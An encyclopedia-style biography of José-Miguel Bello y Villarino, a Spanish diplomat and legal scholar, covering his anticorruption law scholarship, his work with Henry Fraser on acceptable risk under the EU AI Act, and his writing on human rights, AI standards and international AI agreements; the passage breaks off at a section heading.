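# José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Spanish diplomat and scholar of AI law

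## His career in diplomacy and law

José-Miguel Bello y Villarino is a Spanish diplomat, on leave from his country's foreign service, and a legal scholar at the University of Sydney. He studies how the law should deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and how governments should use the technology themselves. His reputation in AI law rests mainly on papers he wrote with Henry Fraser about how much risk the European Union's AI Act should tolerate. With Ramona Vijeyarasa he has written on human rights and AI, and he took part in a study that mapped automated systems across the government of New South Wales, the Australian state around Sydney. His earlier subject, and the subject of his doctorate, was the international law against corruption. (Bello y Villarino is a joint surname, though some listings shorten it to Bello Villarino.)

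### Training and postings

He took first degrees in law and in political science at the University of Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. He also holds master's degrees in law from New York University and from the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate institute where many EU officials studied. His third master's degree, in international relations, is from the Diplomatic School in Madrid, where the Spanish foreign ministry trains its recruits.

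According to the University of Sydney's 2021 *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino biography*, his work as a diplomat took him to Central America, West Africa, Eastern Europe and South-East Asia. Immediately before he moved to Sydney, he was second in command at Spain's embassy in Islamabad, Pakistan, with the title of Deputy Head of Mission. He also worked for the European Commission and the Council of the EU. He spent a period at the foreign ministry's headquarters in Madrid as well, according to *José-Miguel Bello Villarino*, a member profile from SRAP, an association of Spanish researchers in Australia and the Pacific.

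Two profiles connect his diplomatic career with his scholarship. According to SRAP's profile, his experience as a diplomat and international civil servant drives his academic work, and he looks for solutions that are feasible as well as new. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino* (2019) credits him with "the double lens of practitioner and theorist". Both profiles are written in the third person, with no named author. They are weak evidence that his diplomatic work shaped any particular view of his on AI law.

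### The doctorate and the law against corruption

Bello y Villarino wrote his doctorate in mid-career at Sydney's law school, on corruption and international law, with a University Postgraduate Award and the Walter Reid scholarship. In 2021 he went to Harvard Law School on a Fulbright-Schuman scholarship, part of an exchange programme between the United States and the EU.

He was still a doctoral candidate that year. He had finished by 26 October 2023, when the ADM+S Centre's *The Rita and John Cornforth Medal for Research Excellence awarded to ADM+S* (2023) reported that he had won a university medal for research. The announcement does not give the dissertation's title or year, but it quotes an unnamed reader who called the work "a masterful combination of trenchant normative argument and level-headed practical recommendation".

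During this period he also published on many subjects other than corruption. The two biographies list articles on golden passports (citizenship granted in return for investment) and on investor-state disputes, in which a foreign company brings a claagainst the government of a country where it has invested. They also mention trade agreements, the economic analysis of human rights, space research, and the place of women in anticorruption treaties. Most of these subjects involve both public authority and private interests, and he studies them mainly through international law.

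*International Anticorruption Law, Revisited* (2022), a book-length article in the Harvard International Law Journal, is the best guide to his thinking on corruption. He wrote significant parts of it in Sydney on his postgraduate award and at Harvard on the Fulbright-Schuman grant. It is probably similar to his dissertation, although his acknowledgments do not describe it as a chapter.

Bello y Villarino starts from the observation that corruption persists on every continent even though the great majority of states have ratified anticorruption treaties. He cites the 2021 index from Transparency International, a campaign group that scores countries on perceived corruption, which found that 131 countries had made no significant progress in a decade and 27 had their worst scores on record. Although law and conduct often diverge, he takes this gap seriously because a state that ratifies a treaty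 accepts an obligation to comply with it.

Part of his explanation concerns method. Since the Inter-American Convention against Corruption of 1996, the default has been for each government to promise that it will bring its own statutes up to the treaty's standard. He calls the result "conventional anticorruption law", and the pun is deliberate: the rules sit in conventions, and he thinks they lack imagination. He sets three alternatives beside it:

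- Conditionality, where a country must meet an anticorruption standard before it gets something it wants, such as entry to a regional organisation.
- Anticorruption clauses inside international rules that exist for another purpose, such as those on investment, procurement or sport.
- New mechanisms that apply directly at the international level, with no detour through national statutes. One proposal is a global anticorruption court on the model of the International Criminal Court.

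He also divides about twenty-five years of lawmaking into four overlapping periods. In the "transborder" period, states extended their own bribery laws to conduct abroad. In the "international" period, they treated corruption as a broader problem and used the ordinary tools of cooperation between states. In the "transnational" period, other bodies, not all of them states, developed rules for their own fields of work. The "disruptive" period consists of proposals to apply familiar devices of international law to corruption for the first time.

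His account of the transborder period shows how he reads a treaty. In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the first law in any country to punish the bribery of foreign officials. By 1980 a report to the US government put the cost to American business at about one billion dollars in lost opportunities. Instead of dropping the law, the government enforced it weakly and pressed other countries to adopt the same rule, so that their companies would face the same limits. This led to the 1997 anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. At the time, companies in many of those countries could deduct such bribes from their taxes.

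The convention requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. Under its principle of "functional equivalence", each state can choose how to do this, so offences and penalties need not be identical. Critics usually judge the convention by prosecutions, and by that measure it looks poor. In 2020 Transparency International found active enforcement in only four of 47 countries. Bello y Villarino thinks this criticism is unfair because, on his reading, the parties promised to change their laws, and most of them did. If he is right, the convention required too little, since most governments kept their word and bribery continued anyway.

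He suggests that the drafters could have set up compensation for the countries whose officials took the bribes, or helped those countries to prosecute. It is hard to establish whether anyone raised such ideas, because the OECD never published the preparatory record of the negotiations. His impression is that the drafters cared more about declaring a principle than about reducing bribery, but he concedes that this is conjecture for the same reason.

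He wants a fifth period, in which states write less timid ideas into binding treaties. The most feasible route, he argues, is to put "real" anticorruption obligations into trade agreements, which he considers a small step beyond the best current practice. He had already examined the anticorruption chapter of one such agreement, the TPP11, a trade pact among eleven Pacific countries, in a 2018 article. The proposal is attractive because trade agreements often let one party bring another before a panel and penalize a breach. However, the TPP11's parties agreed to enforce their anticorruption laws but excluded that duty from the procedure for settling disputes. Governments may therefore accept anticorruption obligations in a trade agreement and still refuse to let others enforce them.

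### Academic posts and the move to AI

His main subject had changed by the time the article appeared in 2022. SRAP's profile, which he or the association prepared shortly before publication, describes research on how different legal systems handle the risks of AI. It says this work had won him the first Scotiabank Global AI + Regulation Emerging Scholar Award.

Bello y Villarino joined the Institutions programme at ADM+S, a research centre whose name stands for Automated Decision-Making and Society, and belongs to its group at the University of Sydney. The centre is spread over several Australian universities and has its headquarters at RMIT University in Melbourne. The Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine, has supported it since 2020. Lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists work together there to study how automated systems affect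 people.

His titles have changed several times:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Doctoral candidate at the University of Sydney |
| 2022 | Research Fellow at Sydney Law School and ADM+S |
| By May 2024 | Senior Research Fellow at the University of Sydney |
| 2025 to 2027 | Australian Research Council Early Career Industry Fellow |
| Late 2025 | Senior Research Fellow at Sydney Law School and Associate Investigator at ADM+S |
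| March 2026 | Senior Research Fellow and Director of Global Engagement at Sydney Law School |

He may have become a Senior Research Fellow a few months earlier than the table suggests, because The Policymaker's undated profile, *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino*, gives that title beside his article from February 2024. The same profile still lists him as a Research Fellow at ADM+S, while the ADM+S Centre's *José-Miguel Bello y Villarino* gives his later title of Associate Investigator. His industry fellowship is a project with New South Wales's anticorruption commission, NSW ICAC, and Campbell (2024) announced it in May 2024 in *ADM+S Members Awarded 2024 ARC Early Career Industry Fellowships*. His most recent known title is the directorship, which appears in the OECD's *Knowledge Partner Session 02*, the programme entry for a talk he was to give on 23 March 2026.

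Bello y Villarino has done much of his work on AI with others. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar, co-wrote with him on the AI Act while at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, another member of ADM+S. Ramona Vijeyarasa, of the University of Technology Sydney, works on gender and human rights law. Her connection with him predates his work on AI, as he thanks her in the Harvard article for contributing to earlier drafts. Kimberlee Weatherall is a law professor at the University of Sydney, where Research Link Australia's *Kimberlee Weatherall* still listed her in August 2024. She and Bello y Villarino were among those who signed a submission on data and digital technology to the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body. APO, a policy library, lists that submission in *Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino*, together with a report he co-wrote on whether federal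 agencies publish the statements on their AI use that government policy asks for.

He also writes for general readers. His author page at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign-policy think tank, lists a sceptical piece on Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, headlined "Good optics, less substance". In another piece there, he welcomes an AI treaty that the United States and the EU had both signed, describing it as a first step on a long road.

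### Three ideas behind his work on AI

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but subjects them to strict duties because they can affect safety or fundamental rights. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as letting a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine, and most of the rest face few new obligations. The duties on high-risk systems are broad, and much of the detail is left to technical standards, which are voluntary specifications written by standards bodies. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the duties that standard covers. Automated decision-making (ADM) is a wider category than AI. It means using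 any technical system to make or support decisions that affect people, including both simple programs that apply fixed rules to benefit claims and models that have learned from data.

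## How much risk management is enough under the EU AI Act

A company that builds a high-risk AI system can always make it safer, for example by running another test or hiring another human reviewer, so the AI Act needs a rule about when the company may stop. Bello y Villarino and Henry Fraser examined that rule in a 2021 working paper, *Where Residual Risks Reside*, and as far as they knew nobody had done so in detail before. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) developed the argument in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the final law. They think the Commission's original rule was unworkable, and that the law should require reasonable risk reduction with a strong bias towards caution.

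### The rule in the Commission's draft

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to run a risk management process. In the Commission's draft, paragraph 4 set out when the provider had done enough. Residual risk, the risk that remains after control measures, had to be "judged acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider also had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, a standard risk managers call AFAP. Where design could not eliminate a risk, the provider had to add other controls where appropriate and give users information and sometimes training.

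The draft did not specify who would do the judging. Most providers would certify their own systems, so in practice they would judge first. The rule also affects duties beyond Article 9, because providers must take their risk management into account when meeting the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and human oversight. A stricter stopping rule therefore makes those requirements more expensive to meet too.

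The requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP), if read narrowly, does not let providers take cost into account. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that this contradicts the Commission's promise of a proportionate law limited to the minimum necessary requirements. AI systems can behave in ways their developers do not predict, so there is always another measure to try, and a provider cannot tell when it has done enough.

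### The precedent in medical devices

Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw their main evidence from EU medical device law, because the Commission's wording closely follows it. That law, however, includes a definition missing from the AI draft, under which manufacturers must reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. They could not find out why the Commission omitted this definition, but they infer that it intended the narrow reading.

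The Commission had insisted on that reading before. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treated AFAP as similar to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, a manufacturer must keep reducing a risk unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO worked with it on a clarification for Europe. The clarification, published in 2012, required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

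The bodies that certify medical devices reported in 2014 that the change had left manufacturers unsure how far they had to reduce risks. Other commentators doubted that any business would ignore cost. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document. The strict rule had thus led consultants to recommend hiding the reasoning that an inspector would most want to see, which is a problem for the AI Act because it is meant to make AI trustworthy.

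This evidence consists of a position paper from the certifiers, some consultants' web pages and a trade magazine. It documents what advisers recommended, not what manufacturers did, and it doesn't compare the safety or price of devices before and after the change. It is reasonable evidence that AFAP confused people, but much weaker evidence that the rule harmed patients.

Certifiers needed a stopping point, so if a manufacturer shows that its measures match the "state of the art", they accept this as evidence that it has reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser (2023), in a summary also titled *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compares this to a pressure valve. He and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI, since the Commission's draft of Article 9 also referred to the state of the art. They find the phrase almost circular because it is unclear whether technical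 standards follow the state of the art or define it, and for medical devices it seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry.

Large technology companies would then have great influence over what counts as enough. The two authors give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but they worry that it changed its accepted level of risk for commercial reasons, and that a rule tied to industry practice could change with it.

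### Reasonableness and the case for ALARP

Their alternative comes from the law of negligence, which decides whether someone took enough care to avoid harming others. In common-law countries, courts consider four factors:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe it would be;
- what precautions would cost;
- how far precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity.

French and German legal writers also mention these factors, though less prominently. Courts rarely put exact numbers on them and mostly look for an obvious mismatch between the risk and the precautions, including too much care as well as too little.

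The cost of precautions matters to more than the company's shareholders, because customers usually end up paying it. ISO's guidance on medical devices warns that safety measures can make a device so expensive that it becomes unavailable, but also says manufacturers should not use cost to justify unnecessary risk. The fourth factor explains why nobody sets the speed limit at five kilometres per hour. Similarly, a surgical device that cuts with electric current is less dangerous at low power, but below a certain level it no longer works. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would apply the same reasoning to a safety measure that made an AI system worse at reducing errors in medical or administrative decisions.

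This reasoning can also count against a provider. If the remaining risk is too high for the benefits even after the provider has done everything feasible, the system should stay off the market.

They do not want cost and risk to be given equal weight. EU policy follows the precautionary principle, which favours caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain, and they think ALARP fits that principle well. English courts developed its test of gross disproportion in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), and risk managers already know how to use it. They offer ALARP as a possible compromise between the Commission and the Parliament.

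An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks university applicants and is considering three safety measures. A measure is compulsory if its cost is no more than a set multiple of the expected harm it removes. The multiple is one under plain cost-benefit analysis and three under ALARP, while narrow AFAP has no upper limit. All the figures are assumptions, including the multiple of three, which stands for "grossly disproportionate".

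| Measure | Cost | Expected harm removed | Cost divided by harm removed | Plain cost-benefit | ALARP, factor of three | Narrow AFAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.2m | €0.6m | 0.33 | Required | Required | Required |
| B | €0.5m | €0.2m | 2.5 | Not required | Required | Required |
| C | €2m | €0.05m | 40 | Not required | Not required | Required |

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the provider spends €0.2m and removes €0.6m of expected harm. Under ALARP, it spends €0.7m and removes €0.8m. Narrow AFAP raises the spending to €2.7m, but the extra €2m removes only another €50,000 of expected harm.

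The factor can also rise with the seriousness of the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, that takes this approach. They think it suits AI, where some harms are unlikely but very serious. In the example, measure C would become compulsory if the danger were serious enough to justify a factor of 40.

Real cases are harder than the example, where everything has a price. A provider could roughly estimate the income a wrongly rejected applicant loses, but discrimination has no accepted price. The two authors agree that questions about acceptable risks to human rights are not merely technical. For such risks, ALARP is better understood as a duty to justify ending risk reduction than as a calculation.

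### Who should make the judgment

The article also sets out the main objections to its own proposal. A commercial provider has an incentive to resolve every doubt in favour of lower costs, and in the example it would only have to cheat slightly to avoid paying for measure B, which costs €0.5m. If it estimated that the measure removes €0.15m of harm instead of €0.2m, the most it would have to spend under ALARP would fall from €0.6m to €0.45m. The authors acknowledge that AFAP has an advantage here, because its strict wording signals that the regulator will not tolerate reckless companies.

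They also question whether engineers have the authority to weigh other people's rights. Judges have constitutional authority to do so, but critics still doubt that they do it well, and some think the "reasonable person" of negligence law disguises a judge's own preferences. Engineers have no such authority, and they must decide before anyone has used the system.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that AFAP still requires these value judgments, but leaves them to standards bodies and to whatever the industry regards as good practice. Standards bodies consist mostly of people from the technology industry, have little experience with human rights and give outsiders few ways to take part. Their standards usually deal with technical features and procedures, and seldom with conflicts between rights.

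Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want people affected by AI systems to have a say in which risks to their rights are acceptable. They also want a public regulator to guide that judgment, either through a dedicated AI Office or through specifications written by the Commission itself. They cite a 2023 paper by Galvagna for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that civil society groups often lack the funds, status or formal eligibility to take part in writing standards. The Commission had already asked the standards bodies to involve such groups and to bring in expertise in fundamental rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino welcomed this but thought it insufficient.

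Their reply on legitimacy is persuasive, because AFAP has the same problem, though less visibly. Self-interest is harder to solve. A regulator could set the disproportion factor and say which harms to count, but the provider would still estimate the harm and, in most cases, certify its own work. Somebody independent would have to check the estimates, and the article only sketches the institutions that might do this.

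### What the EU adopted

Before the final negotiations, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament each proposed changes to the Commission's draft. The Council wanted to limit Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought might be too narrow. They preferred the Parliament's version. The AI Act Explorer website reproduces the official text that the EU adopted.

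| Point | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that providers must identify | Foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable |
| Test for residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
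| Role for experts and outside stakeholders | None in the rule | "When relevant" | None in the rule |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Absent | Included | Absent |

The adopted article is also limited, as the Council proposed, to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It requires measures to be "appropriate and targeted", a phrase from the Parliament's version, and does not include ALARP.

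Fraser and Bello y Villarino got part of what they wanted, but there is no evidence that they caused it. The Parliament voted on its amendments on 14 June 2023, before their article appeared on 18 August. The people who drafted the amendments could have read their working paper, which had been available since 2021.

The change from "possible" to "technically feasible" may also matter less than it seems. A measure can be technically feasible and still absurdly expensive, like measure C in the example. The two authors noticed this problem in the Parliament's draft. They argued that the phrase was workable only alongside the other references to reasonableness, some of which the EU then removed. They saw one advantage in the new phrase, because the Commission had read AFAP literally but has no record of doing the same with "technically feasible".

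### The dispute over cost

Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may weigh costs under the final text. Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl (2025) think the move away from AFAP makes cost-benefit analysis possible. Other scholars cite Chamberlain (2023) for this view, although that work appeared before the EU adopted the final text. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* goes further and treats the adopted rule as a form of ALARP, so that providers must reduce risk until more effort would be grossly disproportionate. This is close to what Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended. But Article 9 contains no gross-disproportion test, so this reading depends on importing one from safety law.

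Ebers (2024) is more doubtful. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the Act deals with the risks of AI systems but ignores their benefits, unlike medical device law. For example, if an opaque diagnostic system is more accurate than one that doctors can understand, its manufacturer can argue under device law that the extra accuracy justifies the opacity. Ebers thinks it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. He does believe that legislators intended to balance risk reduction against cost, and that guidelines and standards could still achieve this. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported his paper, though he describes the research as independent.

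His criticism only partly applies to ALARP. He is concerned with whether a system's benefits can justify its remaining risk, whereas ALARP mainly compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A provider could still make that comparison even if the Act did not allow benefits to justify the remaining risk.

Another of Ebers's criticisms is more serious for Fraser and Bello y Villarino. He argues that an activity either violates a fundamental right or does not, so regulators cannot treat violations as larger or smaller amounts of risk. Calculations for society as a whole can also hide severe harm to a few people. If he is right, ALARP is better suited to physical injuries than to discrimination.

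The Act's wording probably allows providers to consider cost to some extent. It requires "appropriate" measures and covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce, which would be odd wording if cost never mattered. But the Act sets no limit on cost, and courts have not had the chance to set one because the duties do not yet apply.

### The delay and the draft standard

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Council of the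 EU cited the late preparation of technical standards as part of the background to the change.

The European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Its drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the formal consultation and 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments from 11 September to 11 November.

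The last stage could be quick. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible for the draft, announced an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote on AI standards if the consultation goes well and address any comments in the next version. If they use it for prEN 18228, critics of the draft's approach to acceptable risk may have to wait until after publication for changes.

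The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk as what people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Its definition of the state of the art refers to generally accepted good practice, much as Fraser and Bello y Villarino predicted. The draft describes consultation, including with people the system affects, as useful for setting the criteria. A non-binding annex gives guidance on fundamental rights.

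Fraser and Bello y Villarino worried that standards bodies would decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The draft standard leaves much of that decision to the provider, which has a financial interest in the answer. Fernández (2025) expected technical standards to settle how far providers may weigh costs, but a standard that sets no acceptable levels of risk cannot fully do so. Without further guidance from the Commission, each provider will have to work out for itself which risks society's current values allow.

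## Human rights, technical standards and international rules for AI

In 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, and most governments were waiting to see how AI developed before regulating it. In *International Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence, and the Challenge for the Pondering State*, Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa (2022) asked whether human rights law allows states to wait. They concluded that a state violates that law if it fails to set binding rules to protect people's rights from AI systems.

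### Whether governments may wait

Their argument starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966. It requires a state to adopt the laws or other measures needed to give effect to people's rights, and to ensure an effective remedy when somebody violates them. The duty therefore covers harm by companies and private individuals as well as by officials. Since AI systems can cause such harm, a state has to find out whether its existing law could prevent or remedy it, and fill any gaps. The two authors doubted that governments had ever done this analysis. They worried less about dictators misusing AI than about its everyday use, which affects more people in more countries.

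The treaty clearly supports a duty to check existing law, but a duty to pass new law on AI is harder to derive from it because it also allows "other measures". Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa give states a broad margin to decide if and when the risks call for regulation. They also define regulation loosely enough that a government could meet their definition by creating an agency that writes rules only for the fields that need them.

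Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa take seriously the arguments for waiting to regulate AI. Early rules can obstruct innovation and delay technology that would improve lives. Voluntary reporting by companies sometimes develops into binding law, and Vijeyarasa had co-written an article on the potential of self-regulation in the fashion industry. They think AI is different because it affects so many people and its operators cannot answer the questions about risk on their own.

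Another argument for waiting is that courts can already deal with any harm under ordinary liability law. The two authors reply that few lawsuits have produced adequate compensation or changed how companies build AI. Claims against governments have been more successful. In the Netherlands, a court ruled against a welfare surveillance system, and in Australia, victims of Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, won a settlement of A$1.8 billion. Both outcomes came after the government had used the system on the public, so they are better evidence that courts can remedy harm than that they can prevent it.

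### Nadia and the deepfake website

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa test these ideas on cases that affect women. One is VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence. Another is Nadia, a virtual assistant that Australia's disability insurance agency commissioned to answer questions in 32 languages. Nadia's designer traced the project to the UN treaty on the rights of people with disabilities, which calls for accessible communication.

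The actor Cate Blanchett voiced Nadia. The two authors argue that female voices for assistants reinforce a stereotype of women as helpers, and ask whether anybody would choose Blanchett's voice to give instructions in a nuclear emergency. The case shows how a system that advances one group's rights can undermine another's. Scale is also a problem, because a harm too small to notice in one conversation might matter across millions.

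Nadia, however, is weak evidence of harm. The paper concedes that the risk is hard to quantify, and by September 2021 the agency had stalled or ended the project. A male voice or a choice of voices would also have removed most of the conflict between the two groups, with little disadvantage to people with disabilities.

The third case is a website that lets users put anybody's face into a pornographic video. They leave it unnamed to avoid promoting it. They cite an estimate that more than 95% of deepfake videos online in 2019 were pornographic, and the victims are mostly women. The violation is obvious, but the case only partly supports their argument for AI-specific rules, because in New South Wales the general offence of sharing intimate pictures without consent also covers altered ones. No single state can police a website that operates from abroad, so they call for the kind of cooperation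 that governments already use against child sexual abuse material.

They draw eight questions for governments from these cases, including how to choose between competing rights, when a machine should replace a human, and who should monitor it afterwards. They also ask whether the law can protect people who belong to several vulnerable groups, and whether it should ban some uses in advance instead of waiting to compensate victims.

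The authors expected most states to keep waiting, so they also proposed an interim step: states would have to report whether they are ready for the risks of AI in all the UN's existing reviews of their human rights records. These include the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another, and reviews by the expert committee for each treaty. Committees on women, children or disability could then identify risks that a general review would miss. This modest proposal fits the treaty better than the claim that every state without AI rules is already in breach.

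Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that international law is the right tool. He argues that its categories do not reflect the political economy of AI, partly because it deals mainly with the obligations of states. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa have a partial answer, since a state's duty to protect people obliges it to control companies. But the state needs enough power over a company to do so, and small countries often lack it.

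### How a voluntary vocabulary can shape the law

Technical experts were meanwhile writing their own international rules. In July 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 22989, a voluntary standard on AI concepts and terminology. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence*, considers it a paramount example of "para-regulation", his term for norms that are not law but set the boundaries within which later law develops.

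A report for the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, explains the mechanism in more detail. APO lists the report, *Standardisation, trust and democratic principles*, under his name, and the text uses "we", so he probably had co-authors. A voluntary vocabulary can gain force in several steps:

1. An international committee agrees on the meaning of basic terms such as "trustworthiness", "bias" and "transparency".
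2. Other standards writers build on those definitions when they specify how to test or manage an AI system.
3. Regulators and scholars adopt the same terms. The more people use them, the more it costs to depart from them.
4. Governments may require suppliers to follow the standards. A company that depends on public contracts then has little choice.
5. Trade law adds pressure. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on technical barriers to trade, national standards bodies must base their standards on international ones, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

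ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". If a parliament required the police to buy only trustworthy AI and borrowed that definition, a dispute over a facial recognition system would be about whose expectations count and how to verify them. Whether the system respects human rights would be secondary. The standard mentions human rights only once, as an optional consideration.

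*Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British international law institute BIICL, also predicts that non-binding norms, including ISO/IEC standards, will probably shape future regulation. But the specific argument about ISO/IEC 22989 rests more on incentives than on examples of laws that have copied its definitions. The trade argument is also weaker than the United States Studies Centre report suggests. The report warns that countries "could be forced to accept" systems that breach their domestic standards, but the WTO rule it quotes applies to standards bodies and lets them reject an inappropriate international standard.

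Bello y Villarino also overstates the standard's uniqueness. In the 2023 article he describes it as the only successful attempt at a global text on AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, with the support of all its 193 members. Like the standard, the recommendation is not binding.

### Who writes the standards

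His main criticism is that the arrangements for writing these standards are "far from ideal", both in who takes part and in how they decide. ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, most of them non-governmental. ISO gives each country one vote, but according to the United States Studies Centre report, almost all decisions have the support of bodies from a handful of countries, and company representatives do most of the work. Companies from poorer countries usually cannot afford to take part to the same extent.

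The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also writes standards, gives poorer countries more of a voice because its members are governments. Even there, these countries mostly choose between proposals from the EU, the United States and China.

National rivalry affects the committees too. A director at the Chinese company Huawei chaired the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, but the report considers the secretariat, run by the American standards institute, more influential. As evidence of American influence, the report notes that ISO/IEC 22989 lists the same attributes of trustworthiness as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. This is weak evidence, because the American framework also closely resembles the OECD's principles on AI, which many countries had already endorsed.

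*AI & Global Governance*, a commentary from around 2019 for the UNU Centre for Policy Research, a UN think tank, credits standards bodies with including people outside government, winning the support of important governments and adapting to fast-changing technology. These bodies also bring together engineers who know what a test can measure, and they can reach agreement across borders. In the AI subcommittee, Chinese and American participants produced a common text while their governments were competing over the technology.

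The argument that technical standards are faster to produce is less convincing. The working group behind ISO/IEC 22989 began in 2017 and took about five years, while UNESCO's recommendation took two years and the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI took a little more than two. The standard's drafters also avoided contentious subjects such as human rights in order to agree on terminology.

The United States Studies Centre report suggests that expertise and wider participation are compatible. The US agency that wrote the AI Risk Management Framework held open online workshops and took comments from abroad. The report adds that if Australia passed a comprehensive AI law, the public would need a stronger role in writing the standards behind it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also recommends broader access to standards bodies, especially for poorer countries, to strengthen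 the bodies' legitimacy.

*The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads* (2023), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, has a section on the "misguided application of democratic principles to standardisation". That objection is strong for plugs and file formats, where the main aim is that products work together, but much weaker for a definition of fairness or trustworthiness, which depends on value judgments as well as engineering.

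### Bletchley Park and the Council of Europe's convention

Bello y Villarino has been just as sceptical of agreements between governments. In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where China, the United States and the EU signed a declaration. In *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, he calls the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". He argues that it added nothing to UNESCO's recommendation or the OECD's principles, and that Britain had little influence over the rules that the EU and the United States were developing.

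He saw more promise in a second document, in which ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to cooperate on testing leading companies' models. Its value would depend on whether the companies cooperated and how soon testing began.

Others judged the summit more kindly. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill credited the prime minister with some successes, including the seniority of the guests. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* described the summit as well executed and a foundation for later progress. Bello y Villarino gives such diplomatic gains little weight because he looks for new obligations or institutions, and the declaration created neither.

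The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Israel, the EU, Britain and six other European countries signed this Framework Convention in September 2024. In *A first step on the long road to global AI regulation* (Lowy Institute, 2024), Bello y Villarino welcomes it as perhaps the best global initiative for keeping AI consistent with human rights, but admits that its standards are low and that it has no proper enforcement.

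The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI in the public sector, and allows for bans or moratoriums on some uses. It excludes national security and defence. For companies, it only requires governments to "address risks and impacts" in line with its purpose. A government could therefore comply while doing little about a private deepfake website, one of the clearest violations he and Vijeyarasa had described.

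He explains the agreement by saying that the text followed what the EU and the United States were already doing. He cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as proof that the United States met the standard, and warned that the coming election could change the country's direction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Bello y Villarino expected the convention to enter into force in 2025, but it did not because too few signatories had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Australia helped to negotiate the text but had not signed it by the end of that year.

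### Australia's choice

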